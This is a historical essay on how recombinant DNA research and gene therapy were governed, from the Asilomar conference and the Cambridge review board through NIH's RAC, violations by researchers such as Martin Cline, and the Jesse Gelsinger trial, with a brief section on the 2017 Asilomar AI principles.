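The public got a stronger role in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the spring of 1976, people learned that Harvard planned to use $500,000 from NIH to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work. The biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had already quarreled with Harvard over its tax privileges. He read about the plan in a local newspaper, spoke to Hubbard and Wald, and pressed for a public hearing.

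Scientists from both sides answered the city council's questions on June 23, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. After a second hearing on July 7, the council imposed a six-month moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, according to Leber. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of nine citizens that included Krimsky. The panel met for five months and cross-examined experts who supported or opposed the research.

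On January 5, 1977, the board reported its recommendations, and Harvard got permission to build the laboratory. The city then passed the first law in the United States on recombinant DNA research. The law largely copied the NIH Guidelines, but added some safety precautions and a city committee to check that laboratories followed them.

The review is good evidence against the fear that ordinary people would panic. Watson and Berg had written to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the research completely, but citizens who spent months studying the evidence let the research go ahead. The review is weaker evidence that more public control would have led to very different rules. The board's job was to assess local risks, so it defined the problem much as the scientists at Asilomar had. Its verdict did not resolve the questions about weapons, human genetic change and patents.

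Leber argues that historians and journalists turned the episode into a myth about public participation. Krimsky wrote an influential history of the controversy after sitting on the board, and some reviewers at the time accused him of bias. Wright had been active in Science for the People. Their evidence is still valuable, but they were judging a dispute they had taken sides in. The dispute also had only a modest practical effect. NIH had relaxed its rules by the time Harvard finished the laboratory, so nobody ever used it for P3 experiments. When the biotechnology company Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1983, Vellucci said such research didn't worry him as long as the company paid taxes.

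### Was a narrow agenda the price of agreement?

Berg replied to the critics that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke at Asilomar, organized a meeting for its twenty-fifth anniversary in 2000. He later wrote that the consensus was that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because the organizers limited the questions to safety (excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, 2015). Krimsky himself admitted that a more open process risked losing control of the issues.

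The record of the 1975 meeting supports Berg on this point. The participants discussed only safety, yet they argued until the lunch bell on the last day, and Berg had to call the final vote over a commotion. They would probably have failed to agree on anything if they had also tried to settle eugenics and patents.

But this justifies a narrow agenda only for the conference itself, and the RAC did not form its working group on human gene therapy until 1984. Berg's reply also does not excuse the silence about the patent, because participants could have been told about it and still discussed only safety. The anniversary meeting in 2000, which many of the original organizers attended, concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited new technologies. Opinions had polarized, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves.

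Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. Protesters certainly showed distrust in March 1977, when they disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum on recombinant DNA, chanting "we will not be cloned", and genetically modified food caused bitter disputes in the 1990s. It is harder to show that Asilomar caused this distrust. Some people would have objected to genetic engineering no matter how scientists had made the rules, and a public argument about eugenics in 1975 might have alarmed more people.

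### The fiftieth anniversary

A much broader meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 provides a rough test of what happens when the agenda is wide. The main organizers were Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that 300 people from 25 countries attended. They included social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and about a fifth were younger researchers. They discussed five broad themes, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biotechnology, and the public's part in deciding how to use new techniques.

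The participants could not agree on a single statement, or even on one for each theme, so small groups drafted nearly 30 "entreaties" and the organizers published any that about 10 percent of the participants endorsed. Cobb, who attended, counted 27. This fits Berg's view that a wide agenda makes agreement harder, although the organizers were not trying to write binding rules. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, was "a bit disappointed" because he saw no clear agenda.

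Capron remembered that in 1975 the participants came because of the dangers but were mostly excited about the experiments, and queued at a payphone to tell their colleagues. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said that leaving the matter to experts was appropriate then, because very few people did this work. He now believes that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

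Critics still found the meeting too closed. Stevens and Newman, who sit on the board of a group that campaigns on biotechnology, complained beforehand that only registered people could attend and that participants could declare discussions off the record. They also objected that human genetic engineering was again missing from the agenda. Wain-Hobson was angry that participants agreed to oppose "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, but reached no agreement on experiments that make existing viruses more dangerous. He wrote that mirror life may be a decade away, while laboratories already have the altered viruses.

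Cobb noticed the same gap, but he reports that the organizers explicitly raised the virus experiments and the participants did not pursue the topic. He also heard little direct criticism of the biotechnology industry, even from people who wanted a different kind of economy. Inviting more people evidently does not guarantee that they will discuss the hardest questions.

### The Asilomar AI principles

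In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference center. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles for developing AI. In an open letter in March 2023, the institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

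Blue and Hogan argue that the principles repeated the faults of 1975 and added new ones. The organizers again chose who could attend, and prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Many of the principles were too vague to settle disputes. The institute also promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central moral concern. Blue and Hogan say this drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

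The critics' complaint about speculation is weaker now than their complaint about who took part. AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, and a danger can deserve attention before it has harmed anyone, as the biologists of 1974 believed. But people with a financial interest in AI had a large part in writing the principles, with almost no involvement from the public.

Berg anticipated this difficulty in 2008, when he wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". In 1975 most of the people at Asilomar worked for universities or governments, and Genentech did not yet exist. By 2017 large companies employed many of the leading AI researchers.

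## Why researchers complied

Researchers mostly obeyed the RAC, but the reason is disputed. One explanation is that biologists felt a professional duty to follow rules their colleagues had made. The other is that they feared the government would withdraw their grants or pass a law. Scientists without federal money should have complied as well as everyone else if duty was enough, and less well if compliance depended on what the government could withhold.

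In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal commission studying human cloning, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan combines the two explanations. He argues that scientists complied at first because they were worried about accidents, and later because they realized that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. He found only two known violations of the Guidelines.

The profession and the government were also hard to separate, because scientists helped decide who got federal money. Fredrickson recalls that biologists lost their fear of government interference after the Second World War, when panels of their peers began judging grant proposals. A biologist who broke the rules would later have to ask those peers for money.

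### The grant condition

The Guidelines at first applied only to research that NIH supported, so in July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. According to Fredrickson, Ford wrote to the federal agencies in September. The agencies agreed to require the researchers they funded to comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

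The condition applied to whole institutions only from the December 1978 revision, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (D.C. Circuit, 1985). Researchers could now lose their grants because a colleague defied the rules, so universities had a strong reason to police their own staff.

Even a paperwork problem could put a researcher's grants on hold. Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, had sat on the committee that developed the Guidelines, but he called the dangers "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found through a freedom of information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants stayed on hold for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. They cleared him, and people in his laboratory agreed that he had always followed the rules. Thomas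 may have complied because he felt bound by a collective decision or because he wanted to keep his grants, but fear of an accident cannot explain it.

The first of the two violations Cook-Deegan describes took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where scientists were racing a Harvard team to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a convenient new plasmid called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. The laboratory learned of the approval by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher who had been in the country for six months, thought this meant he could use the plasmid and began cloning the rat insulin gene with it.

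Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that NIH had not certified the plasmid, yet by early March he had confirmed that he had the gene. The head of his laboratory discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and on March 19 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with an inferior plasmid that NIH certified in April. The laboratory announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The Senate held hearings, but the investigations at UCSF and NIH ended without penalty.

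Cook-Deegan says the violation was inadvertent at first, although the drug company Eli Lilly later argued in a patent case that the researchers had knowingly used an uncertified plasmid. In 1995 the judge in that case questioned the university's and NIH's 1977 findings. The episode suggests that scientists took the rules seriously, since Ullrich gave up the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. But it also shows that a laboratory could break the rules, tell an NIH official and keep the violation from the public for six months. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July 1977.

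### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Only Congress could put every laboratory in the country under the same rules. Its members introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a *Reason* article critical of it. A scientist who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

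On February 23, 1977, NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalls that they lost the last of their indifference two weeks later, at a National Academy of Sciences forum that protesters disrupted. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a lobbying campaign against the bills. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm joined the effort to remove the harshest provisions, because new findings had convinced them the research could be safe.

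The bills in Congress helped Fredrickson defend the RAC to impatient biologists. Cook-Deegan sums up Fredrickson's position as telling scientists who disliked the committee to try what Congress had in mind instead. Cook-Deegan also thinks the UCSF breach might have led to a stricter law if it had become public in the spring of 1977, when Congress was still considering the bills. Scientists therefore had a practical reason to want their colleagues to comply, whatever they thought of the hazards.

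Universities did want Congress to protect them from local governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override town rules, and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment softened the override. The chairman of the House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Some professors supported the public's right to check their research but kept quiet during the lobbying campaign.

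By early 1978 the bill's sponsors had settled on something simpler. Burke Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House subcommittee, describes a temporary law that would have lasted two years. It would have:

- applied the containment rules in the NIH Guidelines to all public and private work;
- let the US health secretary inspect laboratories, or leave most inspections to local biosafety committees;
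- let the secretary suspend a violator's research grants, impose a $5,000 fine or ask a court to stop the work;
- allowed stricter local rules only where they were necessary to protect health or the environment.

Fredrickson called this bill the most promising solution so far, but Congress did not pass it. Zimmerman blamed the failure of the 1977 bills on many procedural amendments and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He wrote this while promoting the simpler bill, which failed even though its drafters had removed most of the procedural detail. That failure fits better with Cook-Deegan's explanation, which is that by 1978 scientists increasingly agreed that the risk of an accident was low, the RAC was adding more nonscientists, and the first cloned genes had drawn attention to the benefits of the research.

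According to Zimmerman, nobody in the debate had proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. The bills would mainly have changed who had to follow the Guidelines and what happened to those who did not. Officials also considered using an existing law on communicable diseases to make the Guidelines binding. They concluded that this would work but worried about the precedent it would set.

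The threat of legislation was real for about two years and probably made scientists more careful. But it cannot explain why researchers kept submitting their work for review after 1978, when Congress had lost interest.

### Town ordinances

Unlike NIH, local governments could pass laws that bound companies as well as universities. Cambridge did so after its citizens' review, and Cook-Deegan reports that several other local governments imposed moratoria. Officials also held hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in every town.

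The Cambridge law changed little in the laboratory, and Time reported that most scientists were relieved by the outcome. The ordinances' main effect was probably to make the Guidelines look attractive, because a biologist who resented the RAC could see that weakening it might leave the rules to a city council.

### Lawsuits

The lawsuits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. NIH had published the Guidelines in June 1976 but did not file its final environmental impact statement until October 1977. In the meantime, Friends of the Earth asked a court to halt all recombinant DNA research. A separate suit was filed to stop Rowe and Martin's mouse experiment. The judge let the experiment proceed in March 1978 because NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences.

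NIH did worse in its next major case. The 1978 revision let the NIH director, on the RAC's advice, make exceptions to the ban on releasing altered organisms into the environment. In June 1983 the director allowed two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria they had altered to protect the plants from frost. Two releases approved earlier had not gone ahead for technical reasons, so this would have been the first NIH-approved release to take place. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued in September with several others.

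On May 18, 1984, a week before the Berkeley experiment was due to begin, a district court blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other release. The D.C. Circuit kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment. It lifted the ban on approving other releases as too broad, but warned that courts could stop other experiments if NIH was equally careless.

Rifkin went to court again in 1989 to challenge the first approved transfer of a foreign gene into a person. Steven Rosenberg (2021), in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, recalls that his NIH team was ready to begin in January, after the RAC's vote. Rifkin then announced at a RAC meeting that he was suing, arguing that the review had been inadequate. The team waited several months until NIH settled, and treated the first patient on May 22.

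Neither of these research teams had defied the RAC. Their opponents could sue because NIH's approval of the experiments counted as a government decision. If a company never asked for NIH's consent, opponents had no such decision to challenge. The lawsuits therefore gave private researchers no reason to submit to the RAC, although they gave NIH a strong reason to review experiments carefully.

### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

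Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed the only deliberate violation that Cook-Deegan found. In May 1979 he and his colleagues asked UCLA's institutional review board for permission to try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease and similar disorders. The university's biosafety committee also had to consider the plan, and each committee initially deferred to the other. Cline's group then offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the plan would not have to go to the biosafety committee. In Cook-Deegan's view, this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous for patients and less likely to help them.

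The review board wanted outside advice. Cline resisted because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors, but he eventually agreed to a panel of four experts. All four thought the experiment was premature.

Cline treated two patients abroad before UCLA's board had decided on his proposal. On July 10 and 11, 1980, at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel, he treated a 21-year-old woman with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. He mixed some of her cells with DNA containing a working gene, irradiated part of her bone marrow to make room for the cells, and put them back. He gave a 16-year-old in Naples a similar treatment on July 15 and 16. The board rejected his proposal the next day.

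The Israeli hospital had approved a plan without recombinant DNA, and its committee had asked UCLA and NIH whether the work came under the Guidelines. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway and told neither patient. He later said this gave the treatment a better chance of working. The treatment did not work, although both patients lived for more than a decade and benefited from another therapy.

Cline was caught through rumors among blood researchers, not by an inspector. The rumors reached French Anderson, an NIH scientist who hoped to perform gene therapy himself. Anderson told John Fletcher, an ethicist at NIH, who telephoned Cline at a hotel in Montreal. Cline denied everything. On September 8 an NIH official wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask what had happened, and in October the Los Angeles Times published the story.

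The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of his division. He later resigned from the post. In May 1981 an NIH committee concluded that he had violated both the Guidelines and the federal regulations on human research. Both applied to his work abroad because UCLA administered the money he used and NIH had paid for some of the early work.

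The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982) sets out the penalties NIH imposed on Cline. NIH required him to get its approval for any new research on patients and for recombinant DNA work under the Guidelines. It arranged for reviewers of his future grant applications to see the committee's report. It also withheld $162,283 in continued funding for a study of gene transfer in mouse cells. Cline appealed, arguing that the punishment was too harsh and that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked the right expertise. The board upheld the penalties.

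Later accounts describe a heavier financial punishment than the board's ruling, which records that NIH stopped one of Cline's grants and put conditions on the rest. Caplan (2019), in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, writes that Cline lost all his federal funding. The Institute of Medicine writes that NIH barred him from funding, and Cook-Deegan writes that NIH ended several grants. The ruling is more reliable because it was written at the time and gives the details.

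The greater loss was to Cline's reputation. More than 15 years later, Cook-Deegan wrote that nearly all molecular biologists would recognize Cline's name. Cline had defended himself by saying that nobody else in the country had quite his combination of skills. If he wanted fame, informing every future reviewer of what he had done was a suitable penalty.

The case shows that colleagues could detect a violation and that NIH could punish it, but it is limited evidence of the Guidelines' own authority, because Cline had also broken a binding federal regulation and lied to his patients. Cook-Deegan believes that Cline's actions would have seemed far less serious if he had violated only the Guidelines.

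### Companies outside the grant condition

Companies had no NIH grants to lose, so they are the best test of whether scientists would comply without that threat. The Guidelines had a section on voluntary compliance, separate from the one for institutions that had to obey (Federal Register, 1994). In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, names Genentech and Eli Lilly among the companies that voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production.

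Companies that submitted plans to the RAC risked exposing trade secrets. The committee normally met in public, and NIH had only limited power to protect such secrets, so members had to decide whether to discuss company information behind closed doors. But a company could also use RAC approval to show that its factory was safe. A company that hoped to sell human insulin would need the FDA's permission anyway, and in December 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had asked the FDA and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to industry. Walters reports that Fredrickson was pleased to have helped companies avoid delays in moving from the laboratory to the manufacturing plant.

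Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in 1987 that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a biosafety committee with NIH. Registered companies typically followed the Guidelines more closely than public institutions did, especially on staff training, health monitoring and strict containment. Careful companies were probably more likely to register, so their closer compliance does not show that registration made them careful. Some unregistered companies may also have followed the rules without telling NIH.

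In gene therapy, by contrast, the RAC initially reviewed all but a very few gene transfer protocols, including those from private sponsors, according to Amy Patterson of NIH, who spoke to the Institute of Medicine in 2013. A company could alter bacteria in its own building, but it needed hospitals to treat patients, and many of those hospitals had NIH grants.

**Compliance and what the government could withhold**

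| Type of work | What a violator could lose | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Research at NIH-funded institutions | Grants for the scientist and the institution | Two known violations by 1997 |
| Laboratory research at companies | No NIH money | About half had registered a biosafety committee by 1987 |
| Company trials at NIH-funded hospitals | The hospital's grants | The RAC saw nearly all protocols by 2013 |

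These figures measure different things, and a violation could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, professional duty alone does not easily explain the contrast between company laboratories and company trials.

### Britain's legal route

In 1976 Britain created a similar committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included trade unionists and managers as well as scientists. According to Fredrickson, the Americans wrote a detailed code, while the British set minimum rules and let them develop case by case.

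The British group had to rely on grants only until 1978, when the government issued regulations under an existing general law on safety at work. The regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation, in companies as well as universities, to notify the group and the national workplace safety agency. In 1984 a new committee under the safety authorities replaced the group, but the legal duty remained.

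American scientists had opposed legislation partly because they thought a law would be too rigid. In Britain, however, regulators could change the details without a new act of parliament. Walters observed that several industrialized countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same pace. The British experience shows that a legal duty could coexist with flexible safety rules, though it does not show that British scientists were more obedient.

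### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The main American association of chemical manufacturers adopted a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution, but the program had no outside inspections at first and no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

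*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used the government's register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies over about a decade. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity and allowed for each plant's size and type of business. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than nonmembers, and some results suggested that they reduced it more slowly.

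The two cases differ because reducing pollution could cost a chemical company a lot of money, whereas the RAC was steadily loosening its rules. But the study is a reason not to treat membership in a voluntary program as evidence of good conduct. The GAO's finding about registered biotechnology companies is more informative than the number that signed up, because it concerned what the companies did.

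### Duty, money and the law

The 1974 pause is the best evidence that researchers complied out of professional duty, but it was short. By the spring of 1976, according to Fredrickson, the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He gave this as a reason for issuing the Guidelines before the environmental statement was ready, so he had some interest in stressing urgency. But the race for the insulin gene soon showed how strongly researchers were tempted to break the rules.

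Walters attributes much of researchers' compliance to the grant condition. Most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, and researchers knew that a violation could endanger it. He also credits the RAC's open meetings and broad membership, which made its decisions easier to accept. As a former member, he had reason to think well of the committee, but the evidence from companies supports his point about money.

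Professional duty also led researchers to comply where the government could not easily have forced them to. NIH had no inspectors in Israel or Naples, and it learned about Cline because other researchers talked. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the Guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful. The risk of losing grants gave researchers a reason to obey rules they disliked, and the RAC kept removing the ones they disliked most.

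## Whether gene therapy review caught the dangers

By 1982 the RAC had exempted so much laboratory work from its rules that it had little left to do. Gene therapy gave it a new and harder task. The laboratory experiments of the 1970s had turned out to be safer than almost everyone feared, so they never tested whether the committee could catch a real danger. Gene therapy, however, killed a participant in a trial that the RAC had approved.

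### *Splicing Life* and the new task

A presidential commission on medical ethics suggested that the RAC might review human trials. Its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, rejected the fear that learning to splice human genes would open a Pandora's box, but recommended closer oversight of the ethical questions. That November, Albert Gore, then a congressman, led three days of hearings on human genetic engineering. In April 1983 the RAC agreed to help NIH respond to the report, and a year later the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, asked it to go ahead with reviewing trials (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

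Some members of Congress wanted a new agency to regulate human genetics, and LeRoy Walters and colleagues think the RAC's offer to review trials forestalled one. Walters took part in the process himself, as chair of the group that did the first round of reviews. The group began in 1984 as the Working Group on Human Gene Therapy and became the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee in 1986.

Seven of the group's 15 members were laboratory scientists or doctors, and the other eight were ethicists, lawyers and experts on public policy. The RAC itself reserved only about a quarter of its seats for people from outside science, so the new group partly answered the critics of Asilomar, although its members were still professionals. Its scientists included French Anderson and Harold Varmus, who later proposed abolishing the RAC when he was NIH director.

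### Points to Consider

The group felt some urgency when it first met in October 1984. Martin Cline had already treated two patients abroad without permission, and several laboratories were doing preclinical research. Members started from a 13-page draft called the Points to Consider, which told investigators what they would have to explain about a proposed trial. According to the Institute of Medicine, the document came to include more than 100 questions on science and ethics. NIH published it in August 1985, before any investigator had submitted a protocol, so the group could decide what evidence it wanted without knowing whose experiment it would judge.

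The most sensitive question was whether to consider genetic changes that patients would pass on to their children. Gene therapy on somatic cells, such as those in bone marrow, is meant to affect only the patient, but a change to germ-line cells, which produce eggs and sperm, could affect every later generation. In June 1983 Jeremy Rifkin's group had published a letter opposing germ-line engineering, signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians and a few scientists. A senator entered it in the Congressional Record two days later.

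The group added the words "somatic cell" to the document's title in November 1984, but it still had no formal statement on inherited changes when it met on April 1, 1985, to consider public comments. Susan Gottesman, the ethicist James Childress and Alexander Capron wrote one during the lunch break. The revised version said that the RAC "will not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations" but would consider somatic cell therapy. The RAC approved the paragraph in May, and it remained in force, with small changes, until 2019.

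The refusal was weaker than a ban because the words "at present" allowed the committee to change its mind, and the paragraph covered only deliberate changes to the germ line. Privately funded researchers outside the Guidelines could also ignore it. But Walters and colleagues explain that the refusal was meant to reassure the public and the press that the RAC was considering only treatments for individual patients. Research on those treatments could go ahead without a dispute over designing future generations.

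### The first gene transfer

The first protocol the RAC approved came from Steven Rosenberg, French Anderson and Michael Blaese at NIH. Rosenberg was treating cancer patients with immune cells his team had taken from their tumors and grown in the laboratory. The team wanted to add a bacterial gene to these cells to tell them apart from the patient's other immune cells. The gene was only a marker and would not treat the cancer. Rosenberg recalls choosing a marker to "break the ice" for later experiments with genes that might treat it.

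A disabled retrovirus would carry the gene into the cells. Some reviewers feared that it might combine with viruses already in the patient's body, regain the ability to spread, and perhaps cause cancer. The researchers could offer only limited evidence of safety from animal tests because they had failed to put genes into mouse immune cells this way. They argued that the risk was acceptable because they would treat only people with advanced cancer who had no other options and were likely to die within three months.

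The researchers took the plan to review boards at NIH in June 1988, and then to the NIH biosafety committee and the RAC's subcommittee. Each group raised major objections. Whenever the team changed the plan to satisfy one group, those that had already seen it had to review it again. Rosenberg remembers the process as exhausting and painfully slow. The Institute of Medicine puts some of the blame on the investigators, who were reluctant to share requested safety data for fear of hurting their chances of publication.

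After a heated discussion, the full RAC approved the protocol by 16 votes to 5. On October 18 Wyngaarden ruled that a split vote was not enough for the first experiment of this kind. He wanted a unanimous one. Rosenberg thought this strange, since he could almost never get his own research group to agree on anything contentious. The team supplied more data, and on December 9 the RAC approved the protocol by 13 votes to 0, with one abstention. The five opponents had not necessarily changed their minds, because seven fewer members took part in the second vote.

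Review clearly made the researchers produce more evidence before they treated anyone. Its effect on the experiment's safety is harder to judge. Rosenberg writes that his team changed the plan in response to each set of objections, but he does not list the changes or mention any danger that the reviewers spotted and his team had missed.

### The compassionate exemption

As NIH director, Wyngaarden had asked for more than the committee's majority required. In 1992 his successor loosened review by approving a "compassionate use" exemption, which let doctors try gene transfer on an individual patient without the regular protocol review, according to the Institute of Medicine.

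The argument for such an exemption is that a dying patient may not live until the next committee meeting. But desperate patients are the most likely to accept a treatment with little evidence behind it, and doctors learn less from treating one patient outside a trial. The faster review process NIH introduced in 1993 was a better answer to delay because somebody still examined the plan.

The exemption also showed that the RAC's approval power depended on the director. A researcher could not overrule the committee, but the director could reject its advice or let a doctor skip its review.

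### The trial that Jesse Gelsinger joined

Jesse Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that the body needs to get rid of ammonia. Boys born with no working enzyme usually fall into a coma within three days, and about half of the babies with this early form die in their first month. Gelsinger controlled his milder form with a low-protein diet and medicine, but in December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator.

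The trial took place at the University of Pennsylvania. James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had developed the treatment. The surgeon Steven Raper led the trial with Mark Batshaw, who had pioneered the standard drug treatment for the disease. They used a disabled adenovirus, a type of virus that commonly causes respiratory infections, to carry a working OTC gene into the liver. The trial was meant to find a safe dose. Its 18 participants were in six groups, each given a higher dose than the last, and none could expect to benefit.

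The investigators first planned to treat dying newborns. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, they switched to adults with mild disease because adults could decide for themselves, while parents of a dying baby might feel they had no choice. It would also be hard to tell whether the treatment had harmed a baby who was already dying. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist in Wilson's department, and a group of families affected by such diseases supported the change, although healthier participants had more to lose if the treatment harmed them.

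### What the RAC advised and what changed

The RAC saw this drawback when it considered the protocol in December 1995. Some members doubted that it was right to expose people with mild disease to the risk, and worried about infusing a large amount of virus directly into the liver's blood supply. One reviewer wrote that the trial would be more acceptable if it treated children with life-threatening disease and used "the less invasive intravenous route". The investigators agreed to give the virus through a vein, and the committee approved the trial on that condition by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions.

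NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999) records the FDA's Anne Pilaro explaining to the RAC why the condition did not last. Because of the condition, the FDA had asked for animal tests of the intravenous route. In mice, the virus spread through the body and reached the ovaries, where traces persisted for 90 days. Under the RAC's policy at the time, any such sign in the reproductive organs meant an "absolute stop", so the FDA put the trial on hold. The investigators then tested a newer version of the virus in baboons, delivering it through the hepatic artery, which supplies the liver, and found no trace of it in the reproductive organs. The FDA decided that this route was safer.

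The RAC's caution about inherited changes thus helped to overturn its own advice about how to give the virus. The FDA's reasoning was defensible, but the RAC could not respond to it because the investigators did not tell the committee about the switch. At the RAC's meeting in December 1999, Batshaw apologized for this and Wilson called it an oversight. Most of the studies in the investigators' original application had also tested an older version of the virus than the one used in the trial.

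On September 13, 1999, Gelsinger became the second person to receive the highest dose. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. The virus had provoked a severe immune reaction, and his organs began to fail. He died on September 17, aged 18.

Investigations by the FDA and others found that the RAC was not the only body the investigators had failed to keep informed:

- **Severe reactions:** The protocol said that the trial must pause if one participant had a severe reaction. In the fourth group, a participant's liver enzymes rose to that level. The FDA agreed that the investigators could treat another person, who had the same reaction. They then treated a fourth person without consulting the FDA, reported both cases about two months later, and moved on to a higher dose without discussing the results.
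- **Order of treatment:** The investigators had agreed not to treat a man until two women in his group had received the same dose, because the disease affects men more severely. They got permission to change the order in the fifth group, but the FDA said they did not ask again before treating Gelsinger.
- **Eligibility:** Gelsinger qualified when doctors screened him in June. By the day of the infusion, his liver was working less well than the protocol required.
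- **Animal deaths:** The investigators did not promptly report tests in which a higher dose caused liver failure in monkeys and killed some of them. That dose was about 15 times Gelsinger's, and monkeys that received his dose had only minor liver damage.

The consent form warned that inflammation of the liver could be life-threatening. But at a Senate hearing on the case, Jesse Gelsinger's father, Paul, testified that his son had expected a week of flu-like symptoms at worst (U.S. Senate, *Gene Therapy*, 2000). Steinbrook reports that participants should also have heard about the monkey deaths and the serious side effects in earlier participants.

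The evidence is weak that Gelsinger would have lived if the investigators had followed the RAC's advice to use a vein. An NIH report later concluded that so much virus had entered the liver that it spilled into the rest of the body and set off the immune reaction. An infusion into a vein would have sent the virus around the body from the start. Pilaro also told the committee that the virus had harmed animals' livers whichever route researchers used. The RAC members' other worry, about enrolling people with mild disease, was better founded, because excluding them would have kept Gelsinger out of the trial.

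### The money behind the trial

In 1992 Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Genovo was giving his institute more than $4 million a year by 1999 and was one of the trial's main funders. Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of the company, and the university owned 3.2 percent.

The university's conflict of interest committee had examined this arrangement in 1995 and asked how Wilson could make impartial decisions about research that would affect his own wealth. According to Steinbrook, the draft minutes of one meeting also asked how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left this question out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares, provided they were nonvoting and he stayed off Genovo's scientific advisory board. These conditions reduced his control over the company, but he could still profit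 if the research succeeded.

The consent form disclosed in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such disclosures were very unusual at the time, but the form did not give the size of the interests. In August 2000 another company agreed to buy Genovo. The deal gave Wilson stock then worth about $13.5 million, but the stock price later collapsed, so he may have received much less.

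Wilson said money had played no part in any clinical decision, and the university said he did not recruit or treat participants. No one has shown that he broke a rule to make money. But he helped design the trial and analyze its results, so everyone had to trust that his large financial stake would not influence him.

The FDA stopped all of the institute's human trials in January 2000. In 2005 the university agreed to pay the government $517,496, and Batshaw's hospital agreed to pay $514,622. Wilson accepted restrictions on his work with human participants until 2010. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

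### The reports NIH had not received

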